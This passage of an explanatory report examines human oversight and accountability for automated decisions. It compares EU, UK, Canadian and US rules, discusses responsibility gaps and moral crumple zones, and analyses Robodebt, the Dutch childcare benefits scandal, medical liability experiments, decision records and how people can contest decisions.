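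In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter view, finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for involvement to be meaningful. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), a post by a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that a reviewer needs the permission, time and power to act on that view.

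The committee's condition would be hard for many workplaces to meet. Wrong suggestions often misled even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. To meet the condition, an employer would have to show that its reviewers had some other basis for a view, such as a judgement recorded before they saw the score. The committee also called for an AI bill, prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. The government doesn't have to accept these recommendations.

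### Government rules in Canada and the United States

An organisation in the UK or the EU can avoid the rules on automated decisions by meaningfully involving a person. This gives it a reason to overstate human involvement. The Canadian and US governments have removed much of that incentive from the rules for their own departments.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019 and amended several times since, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The level depends on how seriously the system's decisions could affect people's rights, health or economic interests, how long the effects would last, and whether they could be reversed.

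The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. From Level II up, the department must also have a qualified expert review the system, for example someone from a university or another public body, and must publish the review or a summary. The department's deputy head must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV one. At every level, departments must test for unintended bias and other problems before launch, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

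Tying the controls to reversibility makes sense, but the requirement for a human decision at the higher levels is less well founded because it assumes that a person improves the result, which the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues give reason to doubt. A department could meet the requirement with an official who accepts every recommendation. The expert review is a stronger safeguard because it at least examines the system, but it doesn't show whether the official can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

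US federal agencies have followed a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, since April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. If a federal agency ran the flood model and relied mainly on it to order evacuations, the memorandum would probably apply, even though the EU's high-risk rules might not.

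Agencies must test high-impact systems before use in a way that reflects real-world conditions, assess their likely impact and monitor the results. If the supplier won't share its code or data, the agency has to test the product in another way, for example by sending it cases and examining the outputs. US bank regulators recommend something similar for models bought from a supplier. Agencies must also train the people who operate the system, provide suitable human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet the requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

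Suppose benefits agencies in Canada, the United States and Britain each have a clerk click "approve" on every fraud score. In Canada, the directive applies because the score assists the clerk. In the United States, the memorandum applies if the score is a principal basis for the decision, whatever the clerk does. In Britain, the agency owes claimants the safeguards only if the clerk's involvement isn't meaningful, and the agency is the first to judge whether it is.

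The Canadian and US rules are instructions from a government to its own departments, and a later government can withdraw them without passing a law. They also don't bind the private employers and lenders that make many of the decisions people care about most.

### Who does what under each rule

All of these instruments focus more on whether people understand the system than on what else they know. The AI Act requires "competence", which could include knowledge of a district or a patient, but Article 14 describes it almost entirely as knowledge of the system. The ICO's draft calls for reviewers who understand the system's logic and limits. Yet the call workers in Allegheny County, who had their own information about each case, didn't need to understand the model to notice faulty scores.

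The US memorandum comes closest to requiring local knowledge. It directs agencies to seek feedback, where appropriate, from the public and from people who use the system. But an agency could comply by collecting officers' comments once a year, without ever letting an officer contradict the model's output during a flood.

An institution can do more than these rules require. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own oversight, so the flood region could require every reviewer to have at least one source of information the model doesn't use. NIST's framework and the bank regulators' guidance on models add useful advice on documenting roles and on independent review, but neither requires reviewers to have such a source.

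| Instrument | Interpretation | Validation | Action | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Provider makes outputs interpretable; deployer's overseers must be able to interpret them | Provider tests before sale; deployer monitors | Deployer's overseers can override or stop the system | Who makes the decision; testing on site; whether overseers need to know the place or the case |
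| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Provider supports and trains overseers | Provider tests for automation bias | Provider builds functions to disregard, override and reverse | How deployers staff oversight; what local knowledge overseers need |
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | Organisation that makes the decision explains the logic involved | No specific test of accuracy on site | Person affected can usually obtain human intervention | How strong "strongly" is; what the person who intervenes must know |
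| UK automated-decision rules | Reviewer understands the system, under the draft guidance | Organisation checks that the system works properly, under the draft guidance | Organisation provides human intervention if a decision is solely automated | What counts as meaningful; whether reviewers need information of their own |
| Canada's directive | Department explains decisions to the people affected | Department tests and monitors; qualified experts review from Level II | An official decides at Levels III and IV | Whether that official knows anything the system doesn't |
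| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agency trains operators | Agency tests before use and monitors | Agency provides oversight and appeals | Who may overrule the system; how much weight users' local knowledge gets |

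## Answering for a harmful decision

Suppose the flood region follows its matrix and every applicable law, and a school still floods with children inside. The model had flagged the district that morning, but the officer went to the river and rejected the flag, the duty hydrologist agreed with the officer, and the director kept the school open. The parents will ask who is to blame, and nearly everyone involved can point to someone else whose judgement they relied on.

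### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of "many hands" in 1980, long before Bovens did. He preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance they could not have avoided. He objected that blaming whoever is in charge can punish someone who knew nothing about the decision, while blaming the organisation as a whole excuses everyone in it. Judging each official individually is fairer but slower, and all four parties to the school decision might have a reasonable excuse.

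In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty code, missing safety hardware and poor testing all contributed, so no single person's mistake explains the accidents. She also described other obstacles to accountability: engineers treat bugs as inevitable, staff blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

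### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find the person at fault. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with systems that learn, there may be no such person. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine changes its own behaviour after it is built, neither its makers nor its users may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

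Suppose the flood model retrains itself every night, and one night it stops using readings from an upstream gauge. No modeller wrote that rule, and the director had no way to see it. On Matthias's argument, it would be unfair to blame the modellers or the director for the flood the model then missed.

But somebody chose to let the model retrain every night without a test. That person couldn't have predicted this particular change, but could have predicted that some change might be harmful. This reply applies to most cases in which an institution was careless, but not to cases in which everyone took sensible precautions and the system failed anyway. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the institution can still owe the victims an explanation and compensation.

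Organisations can also answer for harm when no individual is clearly at fault. Courts routinely make employers pay for their employees' negligence. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can also be responsible in its own right if it can form judgements and control what it does. But when a public agency loses a case, taxpayers usually pay, and the officials who made the decision may learn nothing from it.

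Assigning duties in advance, for example in a responsibility matrix, further narrows the responsibility gap. If the matrix requires the modeller on duty to test each night's version, an untested version is that modeller's failure. But blaming the modeller is fair only if they had the time and tools to run the test.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the blame for an accident they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

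In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's safety management and its supervision of drivers. Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, and the company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

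Vasquez bore some blame because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, staying alert while nothing happens, and only she faced a criminal charge.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite a warning that both clinicians and patients could become scapegoats for the failures of opaque medical AI. The EDPS cautions that adding a person to an automated process should not be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. For the clerk with 500 outputs to review, that would mean asking the clerk's managers about a wrong output before asking the clerk.

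### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which staff processed debt notices without proper review, is a good test of these ideas because a Royal Commission and an anti-corruption body have both reconstructed who did what. Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* notes that automated decision-making is older than AI and includes systems that only apply a formula. Anyone at the department could have done the Robodebt calculation by hand, so Matthias's responsibility gap can't explain why the scheme went so wrong for so long.

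The law based each person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, for a total of A$26,000, then lost the job. From January to June the student claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. If the employer had reported the A$26,000 for the full financial year, the averaging rule would have spread it over 26 fortnights and assumed earnings of A$1,000 in each. The student would seem to have left A$1,000 unreported in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the student would be charged A$6,435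 despite having reported everything correctly.

The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

### Who designed it and who knew

Compliance staff at the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy. In late 2014, DSS's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to DHS.

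But DHS knew of DSS's position. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), DHS told two ministers in a February 2015 briefing that DSS had advised that the scheme would need a change in the law. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the legal change. By 3 March the departments had drafted a Cabinet paper that said no legislation was necessary. The paper did not mention averaging, and wrongly stated that the scheme would not change how officials assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

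The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the proposal had changed enough to become lawful. It referred Morrison and five senior officials to Australia's anti-corruption body, which investigated them and reached a more mixed conclusion in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

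- Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, deliberately misled DSS officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging.
- Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017.

It cleared the other four, including Morrison. It also accepted that some DHS staff honestly saw no difference in principle between Robodebt and an older practice of averaging as a last resort. Two DSS officials who had first thought a new law was necessary changed their minds in March 2015.

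The two inquiries differ most over the minister. The Royal Commission suggested that Morrison might have dishonestly avoided asking an obvious question. The anti-corruption body thought he was entitled to rely on his department, because the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission and ministers on the committee worked mainly from summaries. It also thought that if he had asked why DSS no longer wanted a new law, he would probably have received a reassuring answer. The head of DSS would presumably have asked Wilson, who would have asked one of the officials Withnell had misled.

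This is a severe case of the problem of many hands, since each person in the chain could honestly pass on a false assurance. That is a good defence for the minister, but it does little to excuse the government, because an independent lawyer who read the proposal could have stopped the assurance from being passed on. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that competent independent advice would very likely have prevented the scheme from proceeding without a new law.

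### Who was meant to check and who acted

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year in which tax and benefit records disagreed. They looked at the file, contacted the person and could ask the employer for details. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many cases a year. The department could do this only by removing most of the checking.

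The department left it to recipients to go online and disprove the calculation with records up to five years old, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected that in most cases the system would calculate a debt without any contact from the person.

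In those cases, nobody made a decision in the ordinary sense about the individual. The system raised the debt. The department then deducted money from current benefits or seized tax refunds, and sent debt collectors after people who didn't respond.

The outside checks failed too. Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The Royal Commission found that the departments' legal teams were "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). The appeals tribunal rejected averaging in many decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. It stopped raising debts from averaging alone only after the government's most senior legal adviser found in September 2019 that parts of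 the process were unlawful.

The Australian Public Service Commission investigated officials' conduct and described them as highly experienced but "blinkered" to the risks because they were so intent on savings. So a rule that only experienced people may approve such schemes wouldn't have helped much.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution, because key admissions they made to the anti-corruption body cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence is too weak. Both have retired. The Attorney-General has told parliament that all investigations arising from the Royal Commission are finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. The government cancelled the debts and repaid the money it had collected. In Bovens's terms, the officials had to explain themselves to a forum that could judge them. However, the judgement came eleven years after the Cabinet paper, and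 its main consequence was public disgrace.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often for years of care. Unlike Robodebt, this scandal involved a learning system, which the authority used from 2013 to score applications for risk. One of the system's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International described the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

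| Role | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Designed the rule | DHS compliance staff | Tax authority, under a strict benefits law |
| Warned from inside | DSS lawyers in 2014 | A tax authority legal adviser in 2017 |
| Checked individual cases | Mostly the recipients themselves | Officials who received high-risk cases without being told why the model had chosen them |
| Acted | Automated system, then debt collectors | Officials, who could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error |
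| Reviewed from outside | Ombudsman and appeals tribunal | Highest administrative court, which accepted the harsh approach until 2019 |
| Faced consequences | Two officials found corrupt, none prosecuted | Government resigned in January 2021; privacy regulator fined the tax authority |

The Dutch officials did look at individual files, but they were in a poor position to question the model because they didn't know what had raised the score. The all-or-nothing repayments also caused harm. They would have ruined some families even if the model had chosen families at random, so an investigation of the algorithm alone would have missed part of the cause.

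The Dutch cabinet's resignation was a more visible political consequence than any in Australia. But it did little to establish which officials had done what, and the prime minister returned to office after the next election.

### When a doctor follows or rejects an AI

A doctor who works with AI runs a more personal risk of being blamed for a failure they had little control over, because patients can sue. To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused the harm by doing so. In England, a doctor meets the standard if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. US courts generally ask what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done.

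Neither test depends on whether the doctor agreed with a computer. Price, Gerke and Cohen set out the consequences for US doctors in a 2019 article in JAMA. The table shows the doctor's likely legal position if the patient is harmed.

| AI recommends | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Probably not negligent, even if the AI was wrong | Probably negligent, unless there was a good reason to depart from standard care |
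| Non-standard care | May well be negligent, because "the AI advised it" is a weak defence | Probably not negligent, even if the AI was right |

A cautious doctor would therefore use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, and patients would miss out on unusual advice that was right. But once most radiologists use a tool that reliably finds bleeds, a court could decide that ignoring it falls below the standard of care.

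The hospital and the tool's supplier are possible defendants as well as the doctor. In the earlier hospital examples, a radiologist who signs without opening the scan may be negligent, and the hospital would usually have to pay as the employer. If the tool misses bleeds on an old scanner that nobody tested it on, or a report waits all night because nobody can call a surgeon, the stronger claim is against the hospital for the way it organised care. A supplier may be liable for a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI.

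### What jurors might think

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, and they may not reason as the table suggests. In a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 US adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose, after which the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. But when it had recommended a non-standard dose, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose. Doctors who follow non-standard AI advice may therefore face less risk of liability than the legal rules imply.

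In a similar experiment, published in NEJM AI in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to imagine they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
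| AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

Overruling a correct AI clearly made the radiologist look worse. An AI making the same mistake did little to protect the radiologist, since the differences from the first row were small enough to be due to chance.

The participants read short written cases and did not hear lawyers, question experts or deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. But the results could still make radiologists nervous. The EDPS notes that people may avoid overriding a system for fear of what will happen if it later turns out to be right.

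Radiologists have a lopsided incentive to accept AI flags, because their correct rejections never come up in court. Suppose a radiologist is 95% sure that a flagged scan is clear. Rejecting the flag carries a 5% chance of missing a bleed, with the AI's warning on file as evidence for the patient's lawyer. Accepting it means another scan, and most of that burden falls on the patient and the hospital. Many radiologists would order the scan. If they do this with every flag, the hospital is paying for a human review that no longer removes false alarms.

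A hospital can reduce this pressure by recording how often the tool's flags are wrong and why the radiologist rejected this one. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, participants tended to be more lenient when told the AI's error rates. The hospital can also promise to support staff who override the tool for a documented reason. It should review wrongly accepted flags as well as wrongly rejected ones.

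### The record of a decision

An investigator can judge the radiologist or the officials in the flood region fairly only with a record of what each person knew at the time. A useful record for the flooded school might look like this.

| What to record | Entry for that morning | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version installed in August | Whether anyone had tested it |
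| Inputs | Readings up to 8 a.m.; one gauge silent since midnight | Whether the model had the right facts |
| Output shown | Flag, with a score near 0.8 | What the officer saw |
| Interpretation given | "Last season, 8 of 20 flags like this were right" | Whether the director understood the risk |
| Checks made | Officer at the bridge at 8:50, river low; hydrologist relied on the officer's call | Whether the checks could have found the problem |
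| Dissent | Modeller on duty warned that rain upstream had not yet arrived | Whether somebody overruled a correct objection |
| Action and reasons | Director kept the school open at 10:40 because the officer and hydrologist had rejected the flag | Who decided, and on what grounds |

With this record, the investigator would start with the hydrologist, who was best placed to notice that the officer had gone to the bridge too early. The investigator would then ask whether the modeller's warning reached the director. Without the record, the parents would probably hear only that the officer got it wrong.

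The institution has to save the output as it appeared on the day of the decision, because rerunning the model a year later may produce a different score if the model has a new version or a gauge reading has been corrected. People should also write down their reasons before they know the outcome, because afterwards they tend to remember their reasons as better than they were.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that anyone decided badly. Even officers who check as well as expected will reject about one true flag a season, so the investigator should compare this decision with other rejected flags. If officers regularly go to the bridge too early, the region should change the procedure, and punishing this one officer would be unfair.

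Robodebt shows how missing records can protect people. In 2017, DHS hired the consultants PwC to review the scheme and paid for a final report that PwC substantially completed but never delivered. The Royal Commission found that the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, had told PwC not to deliver it. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission later demanded any record of such an instruction, PwC produced eight documents, none of which mentioned it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four people, including Campbell.

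The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions. It also recommended that departments get the final version of any draft legal advice within three months or record why they don't want one, so that officials can't leave advice in draft to avoid having to act on it. Any advice on whether a proposal needs a new law should go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal. The government reported in February 2026 that it had implemented the budget recommendations and most of those on legal advice.

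Institutions also have to keep records long enough to use them in a dispute. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is too short for many disputes. In England, a patient usually has three years to bring a negligence claim, and that period may start only when they learn of the harm. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence that its radiologist had acted sensibly.

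### A written control and evidence that it worked

Forms can be complete even when nobody carried out the checks they describe. A commentary on Mondaq separates the control an organisation has written down, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism operated. Auditors have long made a similar distinction.

An agency's written control might be the rule "a person reviews every fraud score". The mechanism that carries it out includes the clerk, the time for each case, the information on the screen and the power to reject a score. A log of 500 approvals is evidence only that someone using the clerk's password clicked "approve" 500 times. Besides the share of planted errors the clerk catches, the agency could record how long each file was open, which other records the clerk consulted and which scores the clerk changed.

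The same commentary suggests asking what triggers a control and when it operates. A review after the agency has sent a debt notice can correct a mistake, but it can't prevent the distress of receiving the notice. An agency that uses "human review" for checks both before and after the notice is sent may wrongly believe it has prevented harm that it can only repair afterwards.

Keeping evidence takes work, and low-stakes tools such as spam filters don't need a seven-part record. The flood region could keep full records for evacuations and rejected flags, and only the model's automatic log for quiet days. Staff may write less candidly if they expect lawyers to read the records, so the form should ask for facts and reasons but not who was at fault.

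### Contesting a decision

The person harmed by a decision often has information that would correct it. The student in the Robodebt example knew exactly when the job had ended. But according to UTS (2023), a university in Sydney, the letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so recipients could not tell whether it was wrong.

To contest a decision, a person needs to know that an automated system played a part in it, what facts the system used, and what rule or score led to the result. A notice such as "Our system identified a discrepancy" doesn't help the person find an error. The student would have seen the mistake in seconds if told, "We assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year." The person then needs a simple way to send evidence, and a reviewer who did not make the first decision and has the authority to change it. The reviewer should reassess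 the evidence, because rerunning the same calculation will give the same answer.

The institution should also wait to enforce a decision while the person affected is disputing it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency not pursue disputed debts unless the law expressly allows it. It also called for a clear route to review, a plain explanation on departmental websites, and publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Publication would have worked well for Robodebt, whose rule can be stated in one sentence. It helps less with a learned model, because an expert would need test results and sample cases as well as the code.

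The body that makes the decision should answer to the person affected, even if it bought the system from a supplier. A benefit claimant should not have to find out which company supplied the fraud score, let alone sue it. The agency can pursue the supplier under their contract. After the SCHUFA ruling, a company that produces a score may also have to answer. Within the agency, a named official should have access to the decision record and be able to explain the case.

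An agency cannot tell from complaints alone how often a system is wrong, because people who are ill, frightened or unable to use a website may pay a debt they don't owe. If only 40 of every 100 people respond, the agency learns nothing from the other 60. It should investigate a random sample of those 60 cases itself before it collects any money. The Royal Commission also wanted a public body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and usability without waiting for a complaint.

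Winning an appeal may help only the person who brought it. The tribunal cancelled individual Robodebt debts while the department kept using the same rule against everyone else. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the benefits agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases with wider legal significance, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions. When someone shows that a rule or model version is wrong, the agency should stop using it and search its decision records for everyone else affected, including those who never complained.
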